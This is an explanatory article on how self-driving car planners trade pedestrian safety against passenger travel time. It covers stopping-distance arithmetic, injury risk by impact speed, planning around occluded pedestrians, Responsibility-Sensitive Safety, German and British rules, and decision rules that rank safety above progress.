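# Pedestrian safety and passenger goals in autonomous driving: how putting pedestrians first affects speed and trip completion

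## Where a passenger's trip and a pedestrian's safety conflict

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. The car must finish its trip without hitting anyone, especially pedestrians, who have nothing around them to absorb a blow. On most roads it can easily do both, but the two goals conflict in some ordinary places, such as a street beside a primary school at 8:45 in the morning. Suppose the speed limit there is 30 km/h and the passenger is late for work. Parked cars and a delivery van line the kerb for 200 metres, and a child could step out between any two of them.

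The car can keep its speed and cover the 200 metres in 24 seconds, or slow to 20 km/h and take 36. Slowing down shortens its stopping distance (the ground it covers between a hazard coming into view and standstill) and makes the impact less severe if it hits somebody anyway. The car can also stop and wait. Waiting makes sense if a child is standing at the kerb and will presumably cross. If the worry is only that the van might hide a child, the car could be waiting all day, because the van may not move. In the extreme case, called freezing, the car stays put because its software rates no available movement as safe enough.

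Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, describe safety and efficiency as usually opposed, because safer driving tends to take more time. They also give a commercial reason why safety cannot always take priority. Riders will accept only so much delay, and a car known for arriving five minutes later than its rivals would probably lose some of them. This is a reasonable guess about the market rather than a measured result. They add that a car much more cautious than human drivers can sometimes be unsafe because of that caution.

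### From sensing to planning

Driving software usually repeats three stages many times a second: sensing, prediction and planning. In sensing, the software turns raw readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a picture of the surroundings, such as a van, a kerb, and a person-sized shape with a position and a speed. In prediction, it estimates where each moving thing will be over the next few seconds. In planning, a part of the software called the planner sets the car's own path and speed, and it makes a new plan each time the picture is updated. Some newer systems use a single neural network that goes from camera images to driving actions, which makes the stages harder to separate.

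Every stage passes its uncertainty on to the next. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, imagines a car that is 90% confident there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead, estimates a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and is 98% certain that its blind spot is clear. Taken at face value, these figures give a 63% chance that somebody runs out and a 2% chance that the next lane is occupied. Whether the car should change lanes also depends on how bad each outcome would be, which sensors can't measure. The school street is harder in one respect, because the van blocks the car's view (an occlusion) and the planner may have to allow for a child the sensors haven't detected.

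The passenger's destination enters at the planning stage. A route finder turns the address into a list of roads and lanes, which the planner tries to follow. Developers also have to give the planner an incentive to move, such as a target speed, a reward for distance covered or a penalty for lost time, because otherwise the safest plan on nearly any street would be to stay parked. Unless the car takes instructions from its passenger, as some experimental systems do, this incentive is normally the same whether or not the passenger is late.

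German law sets out much the same sequence but doesn't mention the destination. Under the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance on approving and operating driverless vehicles, published on the federal portal Gesetze im Internet, a car must detect other road users, bystanders, animals and objects. It must weigh the risks to everything the law protects, predict how what it has detected will behave, and carry out a suitable manoeuvre, typically braking or swerving. For the prediction, the software must assume that moving vehicles can brake at no more than ten metres per second squared, but the clause sets no similar limit on how suddenly a pedestrian may step off a kerb.

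Better prediction can ease the conflict. Sunberg and Kochenderfer simulated a car that had to move from the rightmost lane of a four-lane freeway to the leftmost within a set distance. Compared with simpler planners that didn't infer other drivers' intentions and temperament, a planner that did typically either halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%. So part of the trade-off between safety and time comes from not knowing what other people are about to do. The simulation had no pedestrians, though, and a driver holding a lane is probably easier to predict than a young child.

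### Everyday risk and forced dilemmas

Public discussion of ethics in self-driving cars has mostly concerned a different situation, in which the car cannot avoid a crash. In Goodall's version, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, too close for the car to stop, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant. The case is based on the trolley problem, the philosopher Philippa Foot's thought experiment about a runaway tram that will kill people on whichever track it takes. Goodall thinks such cases are useful for drawing out intuitions and for testing a proposed rule against extremes. He also lists critics' objections that the cases offer only two options, fix the outcomes in advance, assume that the car knows everything about its surroundings, and hardly ever happen.

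The school street differs from the tunnel in each of those ways. Nobody is certain to die, the car can choose from a range of speeds, and it faces a similar choice many times in a single trip. Goodall also counts how much room to leave a pedestrian, where to sit in the lane and how closely to follow as ethical decisions, because each carries some risk of a crash. Human drivers make these decisions by habit. When software makes them, the same small imbalance in risk repeats across a whole fleet and eventually leads to crashes. He takes an example from a patent on lane position, in which a car travelling between a large truck and a small car moves slightly towards the small car, because hitting it would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, small cars would be in slightly more crashes and trucks in slightly fewer, without their drivers having been consulted. This section covers the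 everyday conflict between a small risk to pedestrians and a small delay for passengers.

Risk analysis defines the risk of an event as its magnitude, meaning how bad it would be, multiplied by its probability. Goodall reproduces a table from a Google patent that applies this to a car stuck behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. Moving left would give the car a better view, and the table assigns a penalty to each thing that might go wrong. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so its penalty is 1. Spoiling a planned right turn has a magnitude of only 50, but it is certain to happen if the car moves over, so its penalty is 50. Both penalties count against moving left, so safety and route do not conflict here. But a planner that used the same magnitudes where they did conflict would accept up to a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian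 to keep its turn.

Goodall is clear that the magnitudes are only examples and may not match any deployed system, but other values give a very different answer. He quotes two that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015: $9.4 million for preventing one death and $13.30 for saving one person an hour of travel. At those values, a statistical death weighs as much as about 707,000 hours in a car, or roughly 81 years. The twelve seconds lost on the school street are worth about four cents, so slowing down is justified if it reduces the chance of killing someone by more than about one in 212 million. Counting injuries would strengthen the case for slowing down, while counting delays to the traffic behind would weaken it. If the missed turn adds three minutes and one pedestrian collision in ten is fatal, the federal values would justify accepting a collision risk of about 1 in 1.4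 million, a limit some 700 times stricter than the one in the patent's illustration.

These calculations stop applying roughly where everyday conflicts end and dilemmas begin. Goodall warns that the value of a statistical life is meant for deaths that planners anticipate across a population, and does not entitle anyone to kill a particular person by paying $9.4 million. He suggests that the value should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. Some engineers would go further and rank safety and progress in order of priority rather than price one against the other.

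### Measures of safety and progress

The simplest measure of safety is the number of collisions, usually per mile driven or per test run. Collisions with pedestrians are rare, so this data takes a long time to gather, and a good record over a short distance may be luck. Impact speed, the car's speed when it hits the person, helps distinguish minor collisions from fatal ones, which a count does not. It also captures the benefit of slowing down when the car still hits someone.

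Near misses are encounters that came close without contact, and researchers have to decide what counts as close. One common measure is time to collision, the time left before contact if both parties carry on as they are. A car ten metres from a pedestrian and closing at five metres a second has two seconds. Another measure is hard braking. Sunberg and Kochenderfer had to use it because they found no suitable model of how human drivers behave just before a crash, and so worked with simulated drivers who always stop in time. They marked a situation as unsafe whenever any vehicle had to brake hard to avoid a collision. That is sensible on a freeway, but near a school it would count against a car that rightly braked hard for a child who ran out. Near misses are useful because they are plentiful, but researchers need to establish how they relate to injuries and often just assume a link.

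Progress towards the destination can also be measured in several ways. Travel time is the measure passengers notice. Delay is travel time minus a reference time, so a delay figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the reference is a human driver, an empty road or an earlier version of the software. Average speed is easy to record, but it depends on red lights and traffic as well as the car's caution. Route completion, which is widely used in simulated tests, is the percentage of an assigned route that the car covers. Unlike the safety measures, it shows when a car gets stuck. A car that stops behind a delivery van 40% of the way along its route and never moves again has no collisions and causes no near misses, but its route completion is only 40%.

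### What German and British rules require

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in July 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021), became law almost unchanged. It requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable and the alternatives affect different protected interests, the system must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority. If every alternative endangers human life, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics.

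The phrase "highest priority" belongs to the second of those rules, which covers unavoidable harm. Under that rule, the car must hit the parked van rather than the child. It doesn't settle the conflict on the school street, because the passenger's twelve seconds can't naturally be read as one of two unavoidable harms. A later rule, which forbids manufacturers to put the lives of occupants ahead of the lives of people outside the car, also applies only when somebody's life is in danger whichever way the car goes. Ordinary driving is covered only by the general duty to prevent and reduce harm, and the rules don't specify by how much.

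Other parts of the bill do put the trip second. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must bring itself into a "minimal-risk state", in practice usually a safe stop, and propose a way forward to a human supervisor. If the supervisor then orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse it. These rules limit when the car may proceed, but they don't help it choose between 20 and 30 km/h when both are lawful. The ordinance comes a little closer. The licensing authority may approve a vehicle only if its operation impairs neither the safety nor the easy flow of traffic and does not endanger life or limb. The ordinance doesn't say how to weigh safety against flow. An operating area qualifies only if the vehicles there do not put people at considerably more risk than the usual local traffic does.

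Britain instead compares automated vehicles with human drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act, which received Royal Assent in May 2024, requires the transport secretary to draw up a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. British law already judges human drivers by this standard, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* points out.

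In late 2026 the standard is in the statute, but the principles meant to explain what it requires are not yet final. The department published a draft in June in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, gives 9 September as the closing date. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) says the final statement is due to go before Parliament in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation.

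The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, which the department regards as higher than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. One of its ten principles would have cars minimise risk to occupants and other road users without disproportionately increasing it for any group. Another would have them be considerate around pedestrians, children and disabled people. The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it because early deployments will be too small to yield statistically significant results, a fair benchmark is hard to choose, and collision figures arrive after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

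The consultation discusses delay in getting the vehicles onto the road, because the department fears that a stricter standard would postpone their benefits. It also reports one respondent's worry that human drivers may become more aggressive around a car that drives too cautiously. Neither the consultation nor the German provisions specify how many seconds a passenger should lose for a given cut in the risk to a pedestrian. A careful and competent driver would surely slow down beside that row of parked cars, but both countries' rules leave the developer to choose whether the car slows to 25 km/h or to 15 km/h.

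## Theory: how fast a car can go and still stop for a pedestrian

A developer who has to choose between 25 km/h and 15 km/h beside the parked cars can begin with the car's stopping distance. Let v be the car's speed, t the delay between a child coming into view and the brakes taking hold, and a the rate at which the car then slows. The car covers vt during the delay. Braking to a standstill takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a), so the stopping distance is

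d = vt + v²/(2a).

The braking term grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed more than doubles the distance.

Suppose the child appears at a distance D that is shorter than d. After the delay the car has D − vt metres left, and every metre of braking takes 2a off the square of its speed. It reaches her at a speed of

√(v² − 2a(D − vt)).

If D is shorter than vt, the brakes never come into play and the car hits her at full speed.

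### A child seven metres ahead

The following example assumes that the delay is half a second, the car brakes at 7 m/s², and a child runs out 7 metres ahead and stays in the car's path. The results are calculated from the two formulas, not measured on a real car. The case is fairly realistic, since in January 2026 a robotaxi (a self-driving car for hire) hit a child who ran out near a school in Santa Monica. The assumed delay and braking are close to those in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on training neural networks to drive. Under its rule for simulated pedestrians who emerge from hidden places, the car slows in advance, reacts half a second after the pedestrian becomes visible, and brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

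From 15 mph (24 km/h), the car travels 3.4 metres before the brakes take hold and 3.2 metres while braking. It stops after 6.6 metres, about 40 centimetres short of the child. From 17 mph it needs 7.9 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 8 mph. From 25 mph it travels 5.6 of the 7 metres before the brakes take hold, and it hits her at about 23 mph.

An extra 2 mph at the start becomes 8 mph at the end because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. When braking at 7 m/s², it is still doing more than 8 mph one metre before it stops, so a car with one metre too little room reaches the pedestrian at that speed.

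On the school street, a car driving at the 30 km/h limit would hit this child at about 20 km/h. If the car had slowed to 20 km/h, it would stop in 5 metres. It can stop within 7 metres at speeds up to 7 m/s, or about 25 km/h.

Slowing down delays the passenger only a little. A hundred metres takes 14.9 seconds at 15 mph and 8.9 seconds at 25 mph, a difference of about 6 seconds. Getting back up to 25 mph at a gentle 1.5 m/s² adds a little over half a second. The car would hit this child at 17 mph but stop short of her at 15 mph, and driving at the lower speed adds less than two seconds per hundred metres.

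The margin at 15 mph is small, though. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it hits the child at about 9 mph. If the delay is a full second instead of half a second, it hits her at about 14 mph, because it has barely begun to brake. A developer who picks a speed from this formula therefore relies heavily on the software's estimates of delay and grip.

### Injury risk by impact speed

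The best recent American curves come from Monfort and Mueller's *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (2024). Both work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. They fitted curves for the chance of a moderate, serious or fatal injury at each impact speed, using 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian, most of them in Michigan between 2015 and 2022. Crash databases contain too many severe cases, so they weighted theirs to match the national spread of injuries in police-reported crashes.

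In this data, an average adult struck at 24 km/h (15 mph) has a 10% risk of serious injury, and the risk rises to 50% at 49 km/h. The risk of death is 10% at about 50 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) gives a broken bone or concussion as examples of moderate injuries, and a bone that protrudes through the skin as an example of a serious one.

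Monfort and Mueller also publish the formulas behind the curves. The table below applies their formula for serious or fatal injury to the impact speeds from the example, for an adult of average age and a vehicle of average height. Combining them is again simple arithmetic and not one of their results.

| Speed before braking | Stopping distance | Impact speed, child 7 m ahead | Risk of serious or fatal injury to an adult hit at that speed | Time per 100 m |
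|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 6.6 m | none | none | 14.9 s |
| 17 mph | 7.9 m | 8 mph | about 4% | 13.2 s |
| 20 mph | 10.2 m | 15 mph | about 10% | 11.2 s |
| 25 mph | 14.5 m | 23 mph | about 27% | 8.9 s |

By the same formulas, the risk of death at 23 mph is just under 2%. The earlier calculation, which weighed the federal value of a life against that of travel time, counted only deaths and assumed that one pedestrian collision in ten is fatal. On this curve, that corresponds to an impact at about 50 km/h (31 mph). At the speeds likely on a school street, deaths are much rarer and most of the harm is serious injury, so a developer who counted only deaths would set the car's speed too high.

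The figure for 8 mph is the least certain. Three quarters of the crashes in the data happened at 19 km/h (12 mph) or more, and the weighting can't correct for minor bumps that nobody reported to the police, so the curve may overstate the risk at very low speeds. Using American crashes from the 1990s, Tefft (2013), in *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death*, put the 10% risk of death at 24 mph, compared with Monfort and Mueller's 31 mph. He also found that a 70-year-old faced about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit almost 12 mph faster, so the risk for an average adult is a poor guide to the risk for older pedestrians outside a care home.

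Monfort and Mueller left out everyone under 16, because how a vehicle's front end strikes a person depends on that person's height. There is much less data on children. *Development of an Injury Risk Curve for Child Pedestrian* (Haus, 2019) had 93 usable cases, 23 of them serious or fatal. The risk to a child 138 centimetres tall, roughly the height of a ten-year-old, did not differ significantly from the risk to a 30-year-old adult. The cases were few and old, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, a study on the website of the robotaxi company Waymo, may be a better basis for estimating the risk to children. It uses German crashes from 1999 to 2021 and accounts for the pedestrian's height relative to the bumper.

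Vehicle shape also affects injury risk, but mostly at higher speeds. At 35 mph, Monfort and Mueller's curves give a 52% risk of serious injury from a car of median height and 91% from a pickup truck. At 15 mph, the risks are 9% and 11%.

Road safety researchers often treat a 10% risk of serious injury as the limit of a safe impact. Monfort and Mueller put that limit at 24 km/h, and the safety-equipment maker Autoliv, using German crash data, puts it at 25 km/h. The Road Safety Foundation, in *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), sets a lower maximum of 10 mph for British roads with many pedestrians. All of these limits can be stricter than necessary for a car that reliably brakes before it hits anyone. In the example, a car travelling at 20 mph hits the child at 15 mph, about the speed at which the risk reaches 10%. Crash data cannot settle whether that risk is acceptable outside a school.

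### Planning for a pedestrian the car cannot see

The example fixed the distance at 7 metres. On a real street, the planner has to work out how near a child could be when she first comes into view. Researchers call this occlusion-aware planning.

The planner first marks the parts of the road and pavement that its sensors can't see, such as the space in front of the parked van. It then places an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of the hidden area, at the point from which she could reach the car's path soonest. Using a maximum speed for her set by the developer, the planner works out everywhere she could be after half a second, after a second and so on. This region grows with time. The planner tests a range of speeds for the car and keeps those at which the car could either stop short of the region or get past before she could reach its path. It chooses the fastest of these, then repeats the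 procedure a fraction of a second later. As the car draws level with the van, the sensors see more of the hidden space. If nobody is there, the planner removes the imaginary pedestrian and the car can speed up.

The limit on the pedestrian's speed has a surprisingly large effect, which a simplified version of the test can show. Let g be the gap between the side of the car and the van, and u the speed at which the child runs out. She reaches the car's path g/u seconds after she comes into view. If the car is very near by then, it will have passed her, and if it is far enough away it can stop. In between there may be a range of distances at which it can do neither. The car closes off that range only if the distance it would cover in g/u seconds is at least its stopping distance:

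v · g/u ≥ vt + v²/(2a), which gives v ≤ 2a(g/u − t).

With the same delay and braking as before and a gap of 1.5 metres, the car can pass the van at 9.5 m/s (21 mph) if the child walks out at 1.27 m/s, but at only 0.5 m/s (about 1 mph) if she runs out at 2.80 m/s. Those are the lowest and highest speeds of the simulated pedestrians in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. Although 15 mph was slow enough for a child 7 metres ahead, it is too fast for a running child who appears at 4 metres. The calculation also understates the risk, because it ignores the chance that she runs into the car's side.

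How much the car loses by planning this way depends on when it slows down. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) compares three versions of a planner in a simulation where the crest of a hill may hide a stationary vehicle. The first checks its plans only against what it can see. The second adds a safety filter, a separate check that steps in if the plan might lead to a collision with something hidden. The third slows down well before the crest, so the filter never has to step in, and it stops in time when the vehicle comes into view. It can always fall back on braking as hard as possible after a delay of one planning cycle (0.2 seconds). This fallback follows the stopping-distance formula, with a shorter delay. A stationary vehicle is easier to plan for than a child, however, because the planner doesn't have to assume a maximum speed for it.

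*OcclusionCBF* (2026) reports a test with moving obstacles that used small wheeled robots in place of cars. The layout copies a real accident in which a bus hid an approaching vehicle from a pedestrian. A robot that ignored the hidden area reacted too late and collided. A robot with a filter for hidden obstacles steered away from the blind spot before it had detected anything, and it still reached its goal. So a machine can allow for people it can't see and still complete the trip, if there is room to steer away and the limits on their movement are modest.

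### When no speed is safe enough

Under the simplified formula, those limits are no longer modest if the developer assumes a faster child. At 3 m/s, the child crosses the 1.5-metre gap in exactly the half-second the car needs to start braking, so the permitted speed is zero. A car that had to meet this limit at every parked van could not drive down the street.

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem, in work on robots that have to move through crowds. A planner that allows for everything each person might do finds that the region it must avoid keeps growing, and within a few seconds the region covers the whole street. Any path through it then counts as unsafe, including paths that people on foot take all day without trouble. (A planner can also freeze because it ranks safety strictly above progress, which is a separate cause.)

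Hidden vehicles raise the same difficulty. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe a car waiting to join a main road beside a building that blocks its view. However carefully it edges out, a hidden car could be coming fast enough to hit it, so a planner that sets no limit on the hidden car's speed can never join the road. They add that a careful car would block traffic if it changed lanes only when nobody else needed to adjust. In practice, drivers make room for one another, as do pedestrians and drivers, and a worst-case prediction leaves this out.

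Limited sensing can also cause freezing. Jiang, Worrall and Shan (2021), in *What is the appropriate speed for an autonomous vehicle?*, note that a simple lidar system detects objects but can't distinguish people from poles. A planner that treated every object as a possible pedestrian would drive far too cautiously to be practical.

Moving a metre further from the van raises the car's permitted speed from zero to about 10 mph, even with a child running at 3 m/s. That may not be possible on a narrow street or with oncoming traffic. If the car can't move over, somebody has to decide which pedestrian movements it may disregard.

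Jiang and colleagues base the car's speed partly on human driving. They recorded a person driving around the University of Sydney's campus and averaged the speeds for different numbers of pedestrians in view. In shared spaces, the average fell from 14.7 km/h with at most two pedestrians to 8.5 km/h with nine or more. On regular roads, it fell only from 20.0 to 18.8 km/h. A second rule treats people standing to one side as if they were in the car's path but further away. With a factor of three, someone 3 metres to the side counts as someone 9 metres ahead. Under the braking assumptions above, a car travelling at just under 30 km/h could stop in that distance.

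This keeps the car moving, but an engineer adjusts the factor until the driving looks right. The speeds also reflect whatever risks the human driver was taking. The researchers tested the controller on recordings, in which nobody could respond to what it did. They say the result resembles a conservative human driver, but that does not show that it avoids collisions.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

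Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, offer a more principled way to decide what the car may disregard. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Human drivers make reasonable assumptions about the worst that other road users will do, since driving would otherwise be impossible. The researchers put numbers on these assumptions and prove that a car following certain rules won't cause a collision as long as the assumptions hold.

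The basic rule sets the distance a car must keep from the one in front. Suppose that the car ahead, travelling at speed w, brakes as hard as it reasonably might, at a rate b. At the worst possible moment the car behind is speeding up at a rate c, and it goes on doing so for its whole response time t before braking at a rate of at least a. For the two never to touch, the distance between them must be at least

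vt + ½ct² + (v + ct)²/(2a) − w²/(2b).

For a stationary obstacle, the last term is zero, which leaves the ordinary stopping distance plus an allowance for acceleration during the delay. If c is 2 m/s², the car travelling at 15 mph in the earlier example needs 7.8 metres instead of 6.6, so under RSS it could not drive that fast with a possible obstacle 7 metres ahead.

When the distance falls below this minimum, RSS calls the situation dangerous and requires a "proper response". For t seconds the car may move in any way within the limit c, and after that it must brake at a rate of at least a until the distance is safe again. In the proof, a dangerous situation always begins from a safe distance, and the proper response ends it without a collision, so the next one also begins from a safe distance. The car runs the check separately for each nearby road user and follows the strictest result.

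If b is very large, the rule rarely fails in practice, but the car drives very defensively. If b were infinite, the car would have to treat every car in front as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and they want regulators to set b and the other limits. In RSS, the passenger's time is therefore taken into account when these limits are chosen, before any trip begins.

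RSS applies the same approach to pedestrians but also accounts for who has priority. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority, and cars must give way and be cautious. In one example, a woman is standing on such a street and might set off in any direction. With a response time of half a second, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², she would cover 50 centimetres before stopping. The car must therefore be able to respond properly and stay at least 50 centimetres away from her. This distance assumes that she notices the danger and stops. The condition also restricts the car's position much more than its speed. On a plain reading, a car driving in a straight line a metre away from her meets the condition at either 20 or 30 km/h.

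In another example, someone runs along a residential street at 10 km/h. The paper puts the distance a car must keep at roughly 15 metres, but its own formula gives about 5 with the same settings, so the larger number looks like a mistake.

At a crossing with signals, priority changes with the lights. If the car has a green light and a pedestrian is waiting at a red one, the car may assume she will stay on the pavement, and it can drive at normal speed. It still has to brake if she steps out while it is far enough away to stop. RSS treats some roads with pavements the same way, because drivers there don't normally expect people to run into the road.

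Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also discuss a child hidden behind a parked car, as on the school street. They limit how fast a hidden road user can reasonably be assumed to move, and conclude that the car can assume the child "will not perform a cut-in". If so, the car has no reason to slow down for the van. This is hard to reconcile with one of the common-sense rules they set out to formalise, that drivers should be careful where visibility is poor. It also falls short of British law's standard of a "careful and competent" driver, who would slow down there. The model allows a stricter answer, because the limits can vary by location. A regulator could set a higher limit on the assumed speed of hidden pedestrians near schools, and the car would then have to slow down much as an occlusion-aware planner does.

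### Blame and injury

One objection is that limits of this kind settle who is to blame for a collision but do little to prevent injuries. On the assumptions of the earlier example, if the pedestrian at the red light steps out 7 metres in front of a car doing 25 mph, the car hits her at 23 mph and she has about a one-in-four chance of a serious injury. A car doing 15 mph would not hit her. Under RSS, the car doing 25 mph is not responsible, because it was already too close to stop when she stepped out.

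Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply, in part, that no driver can rule out every collision. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and a rule against being there would amount to "staying in the parking lot". They accept that a car should try to make up for other people's mistakes. If someone else fails to respond properly, RSS requires the car to brake or swerve if it can escape that way without causing another crash. But they don't want a duty to avoid all accidents, because it might force cars to drive extremely slowly all the time.

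They also argue that the rules both assign responsibility for collisions and prevent them. They prove that no collisions happen if every road user follows the rules, a result they call "utopia". This answers the objection reasonably well for two cars, because both have drivers or software that can learn the rules, and a clear rule about who gives way prevents crashes.

It is much less convincing for the school street. A six-year-old chasing a ball won't follow the rules, so the proof doesn't cover what happens when she runs out. RSS also assumes that whatever blocks the view is another road user following the rules, which fits a bus in moving traffic better than a row of parked cars or a garden wall. The objection therefore seems right about young children and anyone else who can't be expected to judge traffic. A developer could address it by keeping the RSS rules and choosing limits for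 such places based on how children move and what an impact would do to them. The model allows this, though its published examples don't do it.

### What the proofs cannot show

A proof of this kind can't establish that its assumptions are true. *OcclusionCBF* guarantees that the robot will avoid collisions only if hidden obstacles move in ways its prediction covers. If a developer assumes that hidden pedestrians move no faster than 2.8 m/s, the guarantee doesn't cover a child who comes out from behind the van on a scooter at 4 m/s. Raising the limit to 4 m/s would cover her but bring back the freezing problem. The proof can be valid with either limit, so the developer needs other grounds for choosing between them.

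Proofs about planning also assume that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. In RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first assume perfect sensing, then treat sensing errors separately and propose checking the sensing system against about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. A car whose planner follows every rule can still hit a child if its sensors miss the child or mistake the child for a bollard. Faults in the brakes or the computer are also treated separately, under their own engineering standards.

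Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer proof to road testing because testing would require so much driving. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. They estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car is a thousand times safer, and a change to the planning software would mean starting again. This is a strong argument against relying on mileage to establish very low death rates. But a proof doesn't produce a rate of any kind, such as how often children run out from behind vans on a particular street. Slowing to 15 mph there would delay passengers by six seconds per hundred metres, but without that rate nobody can work out whether it would prevent one serious injury a year across a large fleet or one a century.

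## Theory: decision rules that rank safety above progress

Even if a developer knew how often children run out from behind vans on a street, the car would still need a rule for choosing between a small risk to a child and a small delay to its passenger. Suppose the car is approaching a parked delivery van and its planner has three options. If the car keeps its speed, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting somebody and loses no time. If it slows down, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000 and the passenger loses 6 seconds. If it stops and waits for the van to drive off, the risk is zero and the passenger loses 60 seconds.

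These figures are invented. Real risks must be much lower, since a fleet that passed a thousand vans a day with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone at each van would hit someone every ten days on average. But the invented figures are enough to show how four common designs differ.

### Four rules for one choice

Write p(x) for the collision risk of an option x, and T(x) for its delay in seconds. A weighted sum sets a price C on a collision, measured in seconds of delay, and picks the option with the lowest total

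C · p(x) + T(x).

If one collision is weighted as 50,000 seconds of a passenger's time, the expected loss is 5 seconds for keeping speed, 6.5 for slowing and 60 for stopping, so the car keeps its speed. At 1 million seconds the losses are 100, 16 and 60, and the car slows. At 100 million they are 10,000, 1,006 and 60, and the car stops. The car slows at any weight between about 67,000 and 5.4 million seconds, or roughly 19 hours and 62 days. If one collision in ten is fatal, the federal values quoted earlier come to about 250 million seconds per collision, so at these risks the car would stop.

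A hard constraint sets a cap c on the risk and picks the quickest option that respects it:

minimise T(x), subject to p(x) ≤ c.

A cap of 2 in 100,000 rules out keeping speed. Slowing is quicker than stopping, so the car slows.

In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the standard form of this design is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choices in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and the action. The constrained version keeps a separate total for costs such as collisions. It looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward R(π) among those whose expected cost K(π) stays within the limit c. As Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, explain, many training methods turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable coefficient, the Lagrange multiplier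 λ. The policy then maximises

R(π) − λ(K(π) − c).

The developer chooses the limit, and the algorithm finds the matching λ by raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit. In the example, the reward is the negative of the delay, and λ, like C, is a penalty in seconds per collision. Training starts with λ at zero, and the car keeps its speed. The risk is then above the limit, so λ rises, and the car begins to slow once λ passes 67,000.

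This limit applies to the average risk, so the car can save its passengers a little more time by slowing at eight vans out of nine and keeping its speed at the ninth. The average delay then falls from 6 seconds to about 5.3, and the average risk is exactly 2 in 100,000, but a child behind the ninth van faces ten times the risk of a child behind any of the others. A developer who wants the limit to hold at every van has to apply it to each decision separately.

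A lexicographic order works like a dictionary, in which the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match. The planner finds the options with the lowest risk, p(x), and uses T(x) only to choose between those that tie. Here stopping alone has the lowest risk, so the car stops.

The fourth design adds a tolerance ε. Any option whose risk is within ε of the lowest available counts as tied, and the quickest of the tied options wins:

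minimise T(x), subject to p(x) ≤ p_min + ε.

With a tolerance of 2 in 100,000, the rule treats slowing and stopping as equally safe and picks slowing because it takes less time. Qiu and colleagues give a general version for a longer list of objectives, ranked by priority. For each objective in turn, the rule keeps only the policies that fall short of the best by no more than that objective's tolerance, then compares those policies on the next objective.

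| Design | Rule | Number the developer sets | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | lowest C · p(x) + T(x) | C = 50,000 s | keeps its speed |
| Weighted sum | as above | C = 1 million s | slows |
| Weighted sum | as above | C = 100 million s | stops |
| Hard constraint | lowest T(x) with p(x) ≤ c | c = 2 in 100,000 | slows |
| Lexicographic order | lowest p(x), then lowest T(x) | none | stops |
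| Lexicographic order with tolerance | lowest T(x) with p(x) ≤ p_min + ε | ε = 2 in 100,000 | slows |

### Why a strict ranking freezes the car

Under the strict order, the car stays stopped behind the parked van however long the wait, because the planner never gets as far as comparing delays. It repeats the risk comparison several times a second and gets the same result for as long as the van is there. The freezing described earlier came from predictions that allowed for everything a pedestrian might do. Here the car freezes even if its predictions are perfectly accurate, because moving past a parked van always carries slightly more risk than standing still.

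Under a strict ranking, a lower objective affects the choice only when plans tie on every higher one, and two risks calculated to many decimal places almost never tie. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two plans, each scored on a higher objective and then a lower one, where smaller numbers are better. The first plan scores 3.005 and 100, and the second scores 3.006 and 2. A strict ranking selects the first plan because it is better by 0.001 on the higher objective, although the second is far better on the lower one.

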